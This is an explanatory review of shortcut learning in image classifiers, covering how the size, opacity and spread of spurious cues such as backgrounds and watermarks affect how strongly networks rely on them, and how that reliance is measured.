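# How the size, complexity, colour and location of a spurious image cue affect how strongly a model learns it

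## Background and watermark cues, and how reliance on them is measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from labelled images to assign one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. The training images also show things besides the labelled object, such as the grass under a cow, the water around a ship, or a seller's mark printed across a stock photograph. When such a cue appears with a label often enough, the network can learn to get the label right from the cue alone, which is called shortcut learning. It then fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. How strongly a network relies on a cue depends on how regularly the cue appears with the label, and on the cue's size, solidity, complexity, colour and location in the picture.

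Backgrounds and watermarks are two common extras, and there is a well-known case of each.

### Waterbirds and the carton watermark

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs from a collection that includes a pixel-accurate outline of every bird, and pasted them onto scenery from another collection. They labelled seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The scenery is either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 images show a waterbird on land, the rarest combination. The validation set has 1,199 images and the test set has 5,794,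 according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and in both sets each kind of bird appears equally often on the two backgrounds.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in the standard way. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average stays high despite this failure because it weights each combination by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only about 1.2 percentage points.

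ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, contains an unplanned watermark cue in its "carton" class, which shows cardboard boxes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of the carton training images have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, giving the name of a carton factory or of a contact there. None of the carton validation images has the watermark, and a ResNet-50 reaches 48% accuracy on them, compared with 76% over all classes.

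To expose this dependence, Li and colleagues made a test set called ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to the centre of every ImageNet validation image. The watermark was the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times. It did not need to match the factory names, because networks responded to such watermarks whatever their content. The watermark reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and reduced accuracy by an average of 10.7 percentage points across all the models they tested.

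Watermarks also affect classes other than "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random seven-character strings on 998 ImageNet images, using Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters or digits. They then measured how well each class output of 20 networks separated stamped images from clean ones. Chinese strings shifted the outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", among others, and in one network, GoogLeNet, they affected 285 of the 1,000 outputs. The outputs that responded most to the other scripts were for classes where one expects text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

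In Waterbirds, researchers choose the correlation between bird and background and can change it. In ImageNet, the watermark's size, paleness and frequency depend on the images collected from the web. Tests on ImageNet-W can therefore show that networks rely on the watermark, but not how much less they would have relied on a smaller or fainter one.

### What the terms mean

The core feature is the part of the image that defines the label, such as the bird in Waterbirds or the box in a carton photograph. A spurious cue, or cue, is a part or property of the image that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. Shortcut learning means relying on a spurious cue and therefore less on the core feature. Reliance is how much a trained model's predictions depend on a given feature, and its exact meaning depends on the test used to measure it.

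An ordinary test set cannot reveal a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, moons always appear at the top left or bottom right, and moons are smaller than stars. The network could therefore solve the task perfectly using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. New images from the same source fit all three rules. The network's accuracy dropped to chance only when the experimenters moved the shapes to other corners, which showed that it had learned position.

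Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, identify three ways that researchers define a shortcut. Some call a feature a shortcut if it works on familiar data but fails when the data change, some if its link to the label is not causal, and some if tiny adversarial changes to the image destroy it. The choice of definition matters little for a cue that a researcher has planted, because the researcher knows what defines the label.

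### Why predictivity is not enough

The predictivity of a feature is how often that feature alone indicates the right label in the training data. In Waterbirds, the background has a predictivity of 0.95 and the bird has a predictivity of 1, since the species determines the label. A model guided by predictivity alone would ignore the background, but the ResNet-50 misclassified 40% of the images in its worst group.

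Birds are hard to tell apart, with many species and fewer than 5,000 training pictures, while a lake is easy to tell from a forest. So something other than predictivity makes the lake useful to the network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this availability, meaning how easily a model extracts a feature from the input, regardless of how predictive the feature is.

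Hermann and colleagues tested the idea on resampled Waterbirds images. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, to classify birds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while increasing the background's in steps across training sets. They then tested it on congruent images, where bird and background indicate the same label, and incongruent images, where they indicate different labels. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on congruent images and fell on incongruent ones. Both changes were far steeper than they would be for the statistically optimal classifier, which uses the best possible rule given how often each feature is right. The researchers conclude that the background is more available than the bird.

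This is an argument by elimination, and if availability only means whatever predictivity doesn't explain, then "networks prefer available features" is true by definition and explains nothing. The claim explains something only if a researcher names a property in advance, changes it while holding predictivity constant, and finds that reliance changes. Much of this work has yet to be done for natural images. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that it remains unclear exactly what makes features in such data easy or hard to learn.

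### A framework with two features

Hermann and colleagues built an artificial setting in which the two quantities have separate controls. Each example has a label *y*, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers: *z*ₛ, the potential shortcut, and *z*꜀, the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a spread of 1 and a centre at *y* times μ, so it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign, which gives

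predictivity ρ = probability that *y* = sign(*z*).

The distance μ fixes this probability. A μ of about 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a μ of about 1.04 gives 0.85.

The procedure multiplies each hidden number by a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor α, then adds the two results into a single input, which is all the network receives. A larger α gives a feature a larger share of the input, much as a bigger object takes up more of a picture. The procedure can also pass a feature through several layers of random nonlinear functions, so that recovering it takes more computation. Hermann and colleagues call this nesting. Amplification doesn't change the statistical information in the input, so the optimal classifier makes the same decisions at every α. If a trained network's decisions shift as α grows, the shift comes from how the network learns.

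When two numerical features were equally predictive (0.90 each), multilayer networks preferred the amplified one, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues then applied the same design to images, replacing the two numbers with a coloured circle and a coloured square, and the amplification factor α with the size of each shape.

### How a controlled dataset works

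Experiments with images work the same way. The researcher chooses a core feature and a cue, fixes how often the cue goes with the label, and then varies one property of the cue: its pixel footprint (the number of pixels it occupies), its opacity (from 0 for invisible to 1 for solid), its complexity (how complicated a function of the pixels a network needs to detect it), its colour or its location. For each value of that property, the researcher builds a separate training set and trains new networks on it. The test images break the correlation between the cue and the label, so a network relying on the cue makes errors that a network relying on the core feature does not.

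*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses 5,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST to make three training sets, each with a different watermark pattern on every image of a 6. Each pattern has two test sets. The first again has the watermark on every 6, while the second has it on 20% of the images, drawn from all ten digits, so that it does not indicate a 6. The paper trains five networks on each training set, each from a different random starting point, because a difference between patterns means little if it is no larger than the difference between runs.

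Measuring how a watermark's size affects how strongly a network learns it requires retraining the network for each size, although this is the step that takes the most computation. If a researcher trains one network with a large watermark and then tests it with smaller and smaller ones, the effect will shrink, but that only shows how well the network recognises an unfamiliar version of the mark, not how strongly it would have learned a small mark that was in its training images.

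The training procedure also has to stay the same. On Waterbirds, with the same images and the same cue, Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training and obtained a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% with default settings, 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of a cue's colour or position.

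Changing one property alone is also difficult. When Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds in Waterbirds, the visible background shrank by the same amount, so a change in reliance could come from either the bird (the core feature) or the background (the cue). They therefore ran a separate series that blanked out squares of the background around a centred bird.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure compares congruent with incongruent images:

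accuracy gap = accuracy on congruent images − accuracy on incongruent images.

On a Waterbirds test with equally many images in each group, a network might correctly classify 95% of waterbirds on water, 99% of landbirds on land, 62% of waterbirds on land and 80% of landbirds on water. Its average accuracy would be 97% on the congruent groups and 71% on the incongruent groups, a gap of 26 points. A gap of zero would mean that the background makes no difference to accuracy.

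Worst-group accuracy uses the same four numbers but keeps only the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest accuracy over all combinations of label and cue.

Worst-group accuracy here is 62%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes this measure as the standard way to evaluate robustness to spurious correlations, and it suits that purpose because it shows how badly a system does on its worst group. It is a less direct measure of reliance on a cue, because the worst group is often very small in training and its accuracy depends partly on whether those few images represent the group. When Jo and colleagues changed the make-up of minority groups between training and test, in some cases just by dividing the data differently, the scores of existing methods fell sharply although the cue was the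 same. Worst-group accuracy also cannot separate the effects of two cues in the same picture, so Li and colleagues measured a separate accuracy gap for each cue in their two-cue dataset, UrbanCars.

A more direct approach is to change the cue in a picture and count how many predictions change with it. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, argue for this because accuracy on the hard group can rise through memorisation or better calibration while reliance stays where it was. They worked with photographs of ships, where the superstructure (cranes, deck piping, stacked containers) mostly defines the type of vessel. In one experiment they tinted the hull red or blue so that its colour went with a two-way label 90% of the time. Their measure is

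flip rate = share of correctly classified images whose prediction changes when the cue changes.

The flip rate for hull colour under standard training was 0.39, meaning that 39 of 100 correct predictions changed when the hull switched colour. A background cue gave 0.43. A watermark too small for the network to learn gave 0.08, a check that the measure stays near zero when the model has not learned the cue. Across these cues and five training methods, the flip rate and worst-group accuracy had a correlation of −0.97. Worst-group accuracy, the older measure, is therefore a fair substitute for the flip rate when cues are planted in a two-class task.

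Cue-conflict preference comes from research on shape and texture, where the test pictures combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Applied to a cue and a core feature, it is

preference for the cue = (predictions that match the cue) ÷ (predictions that match the cue or the core feature).

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio does not measure how much a network uses either cue. A network that identifies the shape correctly in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape preference of 0.8. So does a network that scores 80% and 20%, although it uses both cues ten times as much. This problem does not arise in a two-class task such as Waterbirds, because every prediction on an incongruent image matches either the bird or the background. With 1,000 classes, most predictions may match neither.

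The measured shape preference also depends on which labels a network can choose from. On the older shape-texture pictures, convolutional networks choosing from their full list of labels averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture, a shape preference of 0.16. When the same networks chose from a few preselected classes on the same pictures, the averages were 20% and 30%, a shape preference of 0.40. Kim and colleagues propose reporting a separate sensitivity for each feature, calculated as the average of 1 divided by the rank of that feature's label among all the network's labels. A label in second place then counts for 0.5 and one in hundredth place for 0.01, whereas plain accuracy would give both zero.

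Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, needed a measure for cues that appear in only a handful of training images. They stamped a pattern on a few examples of one target class, trained a network, then added the pattern to test images and recorded the change in the probability that the network assigned to the target class:

spurious score = share of test images for which (target-class probability with the cue − target-class probability without it) is greater than ε.

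They set the threshold ε at 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten classes. If the probability rises by 0.02, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40 on four test images, two of the four rises exceed 0.1, so the score is 0.5. With one of their patterns, full-strength random noise, stamping just one to three of 50,000 or more training images raised the score markedly. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the effect.

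None of these measures allows for the fact that some use of a cue can be rational. If a background is right 95% of the time and the bird is hard to make out, a good statistician would give the background some weight. The shortcut bias of Hermann and colleagues subtracts that reasonable share. In their two-feature setting they lay a grid of 900 probe inputs over the possible values of *z*ₛ and *z*꜀ and record the decision *ŷ* on each, coded here as 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative. Then

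reliance = (2 ÷ 900) × ( |Σ *ŷ* · sign(*z*ₛ)| − |Σ *ŷ* · sign(*z*꜀)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

Reliance runs from −1, where decisions follow only the core feature, to +1, where they follow only the shortcut. The two features disagree on half of the probes. A network that follows the shortcut on 80% of those probes and is correct on the rest has sums of 360 and 90, which give a reliance of 0.6.

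Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance can change whether a network appears biased. A network that follows each feature on half of the conflicting probes has a reliance of 0. If both features have a predictivity of 0.90, the optimal classifier also has a reliance of 0, so the network's shortcut bias is 0. If the shortcut's predictivity is lowered to 0.85 while the other feature's stays at 0.90, and the features have the covariance of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues used, the optimal classifier follows the shortcut on only about 16% of the conflicting probes. Its reliance is then about −0.67, and the same network has a shortcut bias of 0.67. Calculating shortcut bias requires knowing the optimal classifier, which is easy for data drawn from two bell curves but seldom possible for photographs.

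Li, Gai and Zhang also use the term "shortcut bias", but for a quantity that does not require an optimal classifier. They compare pairs of images that share one feature and differ in the other, and measure how often the network wrongly gives the two images the same label or different labels. For digits in two colours, a network scores 1 if it uses only colour and 0 if it uses only the digit. The shortcut bias values in the two papers are not comparable.

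Every measure described so far requires the researcher to know what the cue is and be able to alter it or sort images by it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls measuring spurious correlations in ordinary photographs an open problem. It therefore uses attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, to see what share of the total contribution comes from background pixels.

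### When measures disagree

Two measures of reliance can rank the same two cues in opposite orders. Suppose a network has ten classes, and a researcher adds each cue to 100 test images from classes other than the target class.

| | Cue A | Cue B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in target-class probability | 0.15 on 90 images, none on 10 | 0.80 on 40 images, none on 60 |
| Spurious score (threshold 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
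| Accuracy without the cue | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the cue | 93% | 57% |
| Loss of accuracy | 2 points | 38 points |

Cue A is more than twice as strong as cue B by spurious score, but cue B is nineteen times as strong by loss of accuracy. The results differ because cue A slightly shifts almost every prediction but rarely changes the predicted class, while cue B has no effect on most images and determines the prediction for the rest. Both numbers are correct, so the statement "the network relies more on A" is incomplete without the measure used.

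Mohammad and Younis found the same behaviour when they applied their method to an ordinary classifier of 26 vessel types, with no planted cue. They replaced parts of one ship with parts of another and found that the classifier's sensitivity was split almost evenly, with 46% in the hull and 54% in the superstructure. They then made 476 images in which the hull came from one type of ship and the superstructure from another. The prediction followed the superstructure in 73% of cases and the hull in 4.8%. Changing the hull mostly made the classifier less certain.

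The same happens when models are compared. Li and colleagues report both the change in overall accuracy on ImageNet-W and the rise in accuracy on cartons alone. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, a method that pastes patches of one training image into another, lost 14.8 points overall and gained 22 points on cartons. MAE, a large transformer that first learned to fill in masked parts of images, lost only 3.5 points overall but gained 30 on cartons. MAE therefore relies on the watermark less than the CutMix model does when reliance is measured by overall accuracy, but more when it is measured by accuracy on cartons.

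### A learned cue and a mark in the way

A watermark can also lower accuracy without any shortcut learning, because it hides part of the object or makes the picture unlike anything in the training set. A drop in accuracy alone therefore does not show that the model learned the watermark as a cue. One version of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, lost 4.4 points of accuracy on ImageNet-W, but the probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 0.01 percentage points on average, so most of the loss very likely had some cause other than a learned link with cartons. For the ResNet-50, the carton probability rose by 7.56 points while accuracy fell by 26.7. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them means that some of the loss could come from the watermark hiding the object, and some from the other classes that Bykov and colleagues found to respond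 to Chinese characters.

The same CLIP model's accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points when the watermark was present. The direction of this change is more informative than its size, because a mark that only covered the object would not be expected to improve recognition. Each class has 50 validation images, so the gain amounts to only six images and is weak evidence for this one model. But every other model Li and colleagues list also gained on cartons, by 8 to 52 points.

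In a controlled dataset, researchers can use a comparison network to measure how much of a stamped pattern's effect is learned. Yang and colleagues trained some networks without any stamped images and tested them on the same stamped pictures as the others. The pattern's effect on these networks cannot come from a learned association, so it serves as a baseline, and only the effect above that baseline counts as learning.

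Mohammad and Younis could not retrain a network for every ship part, so they used edited images as the control. Besides swapping in the hull of a different type of ship, they swapped in the hull of another ship of the same type. This leaves similar seams and retouching, but the classifier's prediction should stay the same. Averaged over the parts, a swap between types changed the classifier's decision with probability 0.18, and subtracting the rate for same-type swaps left 0.06. About two thirds of the apparent influence therefore came from the editing itself and from ordinary variation among ships of one type. The correction assumes that both kinds of swap leave equally bad seams. They tested this by using donor ships whose shapes matched poorly. The seams got worse, but the hull's corrected share stayed the same.

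## The size and opacity of the cue

A watermark's pixel footprint is the number of pixels it covers, its opacity is how solid or faint it looks, and its spread is how far it extends across the picture. Footprint and spread are easy to confuse because a mark that extends further usually covers more pixels. The evidence is best for footprint, which researchers have varied on its own in simple drawings while holding predictivity constant.

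### Pixel footprint

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, drew ten features on a black background: three shapes (square, triangle and plus sign), three textures (banded, blocky and wavy) and four colours (red, green, blue and yellow circles). Each image contains two of these features, and each of the 45 possible pairs is a class. They divided the classes into nine datasets of five, so that every feature appears in exactly one class per dataset. In one dataset, for example, the plus sign might appear only with the wavy texture, and the blue circle only with the triangle. A network can therefore identify a class from either of its features alone, so both have a predictivity of 1.

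They call this design a pairs matrix. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset, with 300 training images per class, and then tested it on images of all 45 pairs, including the 40 that were not in its training set. A picture of a plus sign with a blue circle now fits two classes, and the network's choice between them shows which feature has more influence. The score for each feature is

preference = (test images where the network chose the feature's class) ÷ (test images containing the feature).

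Each feature occurs in nine of the 45 pairs, with 100 test images per pair, so it appears in 900 test images. If a network chose the plus sign's class for 540 of those images, the plus sign would have a preference of 0.6. Wolff and Wolff averaged the scores over all nine datasets and five training runs.

To test the effect of size, Wolff and Wolff made one shape, one texture and one colour large, another of each small, and the rest medium. Preference for a feature rose roughly linearly with its number of pixels. The large features might also have been the easiest to recognise, so they repeated the experiment with the large and small features exchanged and the medium ones unchanged. The order of preference reversed. They conclude that a network has no general preference for colour, shape or texture once the pixel counts are equal.

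Preference for a feature depended on pixel count, but it also fell when the feature was missing from some of its class's training images, when its hue varied, or when its hue was close to another feature's. Wolff and Wolff summarise this as signal minus noise, with pixel count as the signal. Their summary gives the direction of each effect but cannot predict a score, because its terms have no common unit.

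Neither feature in a pairs matrix is spurious, since both define the class. Each feature is also the same size in the test images as in training, so a high score may partly reflect a larger response at test time rather than stronger learning. Wolff and Wolff report that enlarging a feature in the test images was enough to change a trained network's apparent preference.

Hermann and colleagues varied the area of a cue that is less reliable than the core feature. In their images, the colour of a circle is the potential shortcut and the colour of a square is the core feature. Both shapes lie at random positions, without overlapping, in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The circle's area increases from 400 pixels to as many as 2,000, or from 0.8% to 4.0% of the image.

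When both colours had a predictivity of 0.90, the shortcut bias of a ResNet-18 rose as the circle grew. When the circle was four times its starting size, the network was biased towards it even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. Shortcut bias is the difference from the optimal classifier, which mostly follows the square in that case, so the network need not have followed the circle more often than the square.

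A plausible reason for this is that a ResNet ends by averaging each of its final feature maps over the whole image. If one map responds to red pixels, its average is proportional to the number of red pixels, so a red circle with four times the pixels produces a signal four times as large, wherever it is in the image.

### Larger birds and missing backgrounds

The background often covers most of a photograph. To find out whether this contributes to the background's effect on a model, Hermann and colleagues made new versions of Waterbirds with eight species from each class. They varied how predictive the background was, as in their first Waterbirds test, and also varied the size of the bird, from 5% to 95% on their scale. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change to the images and tested them on 400 incongruent images.

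Accuracy on these images rose as the birds became larger. Attribution maps showed that a network trained on birds at the 40% setting relied mainly on the background, while one trained on birds at 80% relied mainly on the bird.

A larger bird also hides more of the background, so the separate series by Hermann and colleagues with blanked-out backgrounds is the cleaner test. They divided each picture into a three-by-three grid, placed the bird in the middle, and blanked out between one and eight of the surrounding squares. The bird stayed the same, but accuracy on incongruent images still rose as more of the background disappeared, so shrinking the background cue is enough to reduce reliance on it.

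However, blanking out squares may have changed more than the background's footprint. A single remaining square might show only sky or leaves, making it hard to tell a lake from a forest, so the visible background would also be less predictive than the full one. The coloured circles do not have this problem, because a small red circle is just as red as a large one. They are therefore the better evidence that footprint has an effect of its own, and the bird images are evidence that the effect runs in the same direction in photographs.

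The effect was also in the same direction for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, although pretraining made it less dependent on the background overall. Hermann and colleagues trained only the network's last layer on the birds. The size of the background can therefore affect how a network weights features it already has, even when it learns no new ones.

### Small patches and scattered noise

A cue that covers the whole image can be faint at every point. Yang and colleagues compared three small patterns of increasing strength, such as a yellow square in the top left corner, with three patterns of random noise that cover the whole image. The noise patterns have maximum values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, where 1 is full brightness. The researchers added one pattern at a time to a few training images from one class and measured the result with their spurious score.

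The noise patterns generally had higher scores than the small patterns. The strongest noise pattern needed only one to three marked images to be learned. The small patterns were harder to learn, and the result depended on the network. A simple fully connected network learned the strongest small pattern from fewer than 100 marked images, a small convolutional network needed somewhat more, and ResNets did not learn it.

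Natural backgrounds can also affect a model's predictions when they are rare in the training data. From a collection of photographs sorted by object and context, Yang and colleagues removed every training image with one context, such as autumn scenery, and put back a few from a single class. In five of nine trials, putting back ten images made a ResNet-50 assign significantly more test images with that context to that class.

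The noise patterns also changed the images more than the concentrated cues did, so these results may not mean that networks learn scattered cues more easily. Yang and colleagues measured the length of each change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The average lengths on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were as follows.

| Pattern | Average length of the change |
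|---|---|
| Small pattern 1 | 0.84 |
| Small pattern 2 | 2.57 |
| Small pattern 3 | 4.34 |
| Noise up to 0.25 | 7.72 |
| Noise up to 0.5 | 14.54 |
| Noise up to 1.0 | 23.20 |

Even the weakest noise pattern is longer than the strongest small pattern. Across all the patterns, the correlation between length and spurious score was 0.91 on handwritten digits, 0.84 on pictures of clothing and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. The scores therefore don't show whether spread has an effect separate from length. To test that, a researcher would have to compare a concentrated pattern with a scattered one of the same length.

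Such a pair is easy to construct. The following is an illustration and not an experiment. If a fixed pattern changes *n* pixels by the same amount *a*, then

length = √(*n* × *a*²) = *a*√*n*.

Changing 100 pixels by 0.2 gives a length of 0.2 × √100 = 2, and changing 4 pixels by 1.0 gives 1.0 × √4 = 2. A faint pattern can therefore have the same length as a bright one if it covers more pixels, in this case 25 times as many.

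The simplest kind of detector illustrates why length could matter. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Its squared weights must add up to 1 in this example, so that it cannot respond more strongly just by using larger weights. The best detector for the faint pattern gives each of the 100 pixels a weight of 0.1, and its response is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2. The best detector for the bright pattern gives each of the 4 pixels a weight of 0.5, and its response is 4 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 2. The two patterns are therefore equally easy for this kind of detector to pick up.

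By this measure, opacity has more effect than footprint. Doubling the opacity *a* doubles the length, while doubling the number of pixels *n* multiplies it by only about 1.4, so a watermark at half the opacity needs four times as many pixels to compensate. The length also has an upper limit, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Yang and colleagues' strongest noise pattern would have a length of about 32 by itself, but they had to cap pixel values at 1 where the pattern was added to bright pixels, which reduced the average length to 23.20.

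The formula describes a fixed pattern at a fixed place, so it does not cover the circles used by Hermann and colleagues, which moved around the picture. For those circles, the pixel count itself may be the better measure. Wolff and Wolff used only three size groups, which is too few to tell whether preference follows the pixel count or its square root.

Length also ignores how much the picture varies without the cue. In a mathematical model based on linear regression, Yang and colleagues found that the important quantity is

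signal-to-noise ratio = length² ÷ variance,

where the variance measures how much the part of the input that contains the cue fluctuates from image to image. When this ratio is high, a tiny share of marked images changes the model's predictions sharply. They do not claim that the result carries over to neural networks, but it helps to explain some cases that length alone gets wrong.

### Opacity

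Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, used watermarks to make a published set of images useless for training. They wrote the number of the class across every training image in handwritten digits. In CIFAR-10, for example, aeroplanes are class 0, so each aeroplane had a handwritten zero on it. Opacity is the parameter α in

marked pixel = α + (1 − α) × original pixel,

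which applies only where the digit lies. At α = 0 the digit is invisible, and at α = 1 it is solid white.

A white digit blended in at opacity α changes each pixel it covers by α × (1 − original pixel), so the change depends on the picture underneath. At α = 0.5, the digit changes a black pixel by 0.5, a light grey pixel of 0.6 by 0.2, and a white pixel not at all. Two watermarks with the same opacity can therefore change their images by very different amounts, and a study that reports only the opacity leaves out how much the mark contrasts with the photographs.

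Evtimov and colleagues tested the trained networks on images without watermarks. Low accuracy on these images means that a network had learned the digits instead of the objects. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached over 70%. One trained on images with watermarks at α = 0.5 stayed below 40%, even with the best of several learning rates and random starting points. Even the faintest watermarks they tried lowered accuracy substantially. On ImageNet, watermarks at α = 0.5 reduced accuracy from over 50% to below 30%.

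These watermarks were on every training image and always indicated the right class. Once a network can detect such a mark, it makes few training errors, so further training does little to make it learn the object. A watermark that matched the class only 90% of the time might have to be more opaque to have the same effect.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used the opacity of a watermark as the cue. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell whether celebrities in photographs were smiling. Every photograph had the watermark in its lower right corner, with an opacity between 0 and 1. In the training data, the opacity was above 0.5 for 98% of the people who were smiling and below 0.5 for 98% of those who were not.

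The network was right 51.3% of the time on a test set with equally many photographs in all four groups. A network that used only the watermark would score 50%. Accuracy in the worst group was 7.3%. In another version of the data, smiling people had mostly pale watermarks, while people who were not smiling had pale and opaque ones equally often. Average accuracy was 59.4% in that version, and accuracy in the worst group fell to 1.0%.

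A network can thus learn from only 800 training images to distinguish degrees of opacity in one corner of a picture, and rely on them almost entirely. But we can't tell from this whether networks rely less on faint watermarks than on solid ones, because the cue was the difference in opacity between the two. Testing that would require several training sets, each using a watermark of a different opacity that is present in some images and absent from others.

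Two experiments on backgrounds come closer to this question. Hermann and colleagues added random noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds images, which made the scenery harder to see without changing its area. The stronger the noise, the more the networks relied on the bird. They also describe an experiment by Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), who used pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another and filled the background with the same texture. As they faded the background, networks classified more of the pictures by shape. Those networks were already trained, so the experiment does not show how strongly they would have learned a paler background.

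### A single pixel

Larger cues do not always have more influence than smaller ones. Hermann and colleagues cite *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2020), in which networks classified images by individual pixels instead of the larger content of the image.

Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) also found a very strong effect in handwritten digits. They added one pixel to every training image, at a position that indicated the class. Their network classified 100% of test images correctly with the pixel present but only 13% without it, when guessing would give about 10%. The network had learned almost nothing about the digit, even though the digit was as predictive as the pixel.

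The formula *a*√*n* does not explain this. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a length of 1. Yang and colleagues used a pattern resembling the digit 1, and its average length on the same kind of images was 5.98. By length alone, the network should have relied on the digit.

The signal-to-noise ratio is a better explanation. The pixel is identical in every image of its class, while people write the same digit in many different ways. Wolff and Wolff tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with less and less varied training digits, keeping only those closest to the average for their class. With the full range of handwriting, the network again failed on digits without the pixel. As the training digits became more uniform, accuracy on digits alone rose and accuracy on the pixel alone fell. When the training digits were within 5% of the average, the network recognised ordinary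 test digits fairly well without the pixel.

The larger feature has more influence if it is about as consistent as the smaller one. This was true in the pairs matrix, where every feature was a simple drawing. It is seldom true in photographs, where a bird appears in many poses but a seller's watermark looks the same each time.

A few pixels are also enough in colour photographs. Besides their digits, Evtimov and colleagues set a fixed group of scattered points to maximum brightness for each class. On average this changed 22 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and it kept accuracy on clean images at or below 40%. If the original values averaged 0.5, the length of the change would be about 0.5 × √22 ≈ 2.3, which is shorter than Yang and colleagues' strongest small pattern, which ResNets did not learn. But Evtimov and colleagues marked every training image, while Yang and colleagues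 marked only a small share, so a model can evidently learn a weak cue if it is common enough.

There must still be a lower limit on size, since the watermark that Mohammad and Younis put on their photographs of ships was too small for the network to learn. This limit also depends on how much the images vary and how many of them contain the cue, so no single pixel count applies to all images.

### Patterns too faint to see

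The opposite extreme is a cue that covers the whole picture but changes each pixel too little for a person to notice. Researchers have developed such patterns to protect personal photographs, because a network trained on the altered pictures learns little that works on ordinary ones.

One such method, by Fowl and colleagues (2021), changes each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 255, or about 0.031. By the formula, these small changes can add up to a length of as much as 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.7 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same as changing three values from black to full brightness. Evtimov and colleagues found that networks trained on these images reached up to 60% accuracy on clean ones, compared with over 70% for ordinary training. The protection was weaker than that of the 22 bright points, as expected from the lengths, but the two methods differ in other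 ways, and Fowl and colleagues' method may work better with other settings.

Small changes add up like this only if they have something in common across the images of a class. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They took the patterns from five versions of these methods, without the photographs, and trained a linear model, which can only compute weighted sums, to identify each pattern's class. It classified 100% of the patterns correctly for four versions and 91.5% for the fifth. The same kind of model classified only 49.9% of the original photographs correctly.

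Yu and colleagues then generated their own simple class patterns that a weighted sum could separate. These disrupted training as much as the earlier methods did, but took seconds rather than dozens of hours to generate for ImageNet. This is the case that *a*√*n* explains best, because the pattern is weak at every point but a detector can add up its effect over thousands of points.

A faint cue spread over the whole picture can be fragile, however. Evtimov and colleagues also brightened or darkened overlapping squares across each image by about 10%, in a fixed arrangement for each class. Models trained on these images scored below 40% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The effect disappeared when the images were randomly shifted, rotated, brightened and darkened during training, and they recommend changing the brightness of the squares by 30% to withstand this. The scattered bright points kept their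 effect under the same treatment. Random brightness changes vary the images in the same way as the faint squares, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio even though the squares still cover as much of the picture.

Invisible cues also occur without anyone planting them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. Photographs of football tend to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land, for example, so a trace of the lens gives some information about the subject.

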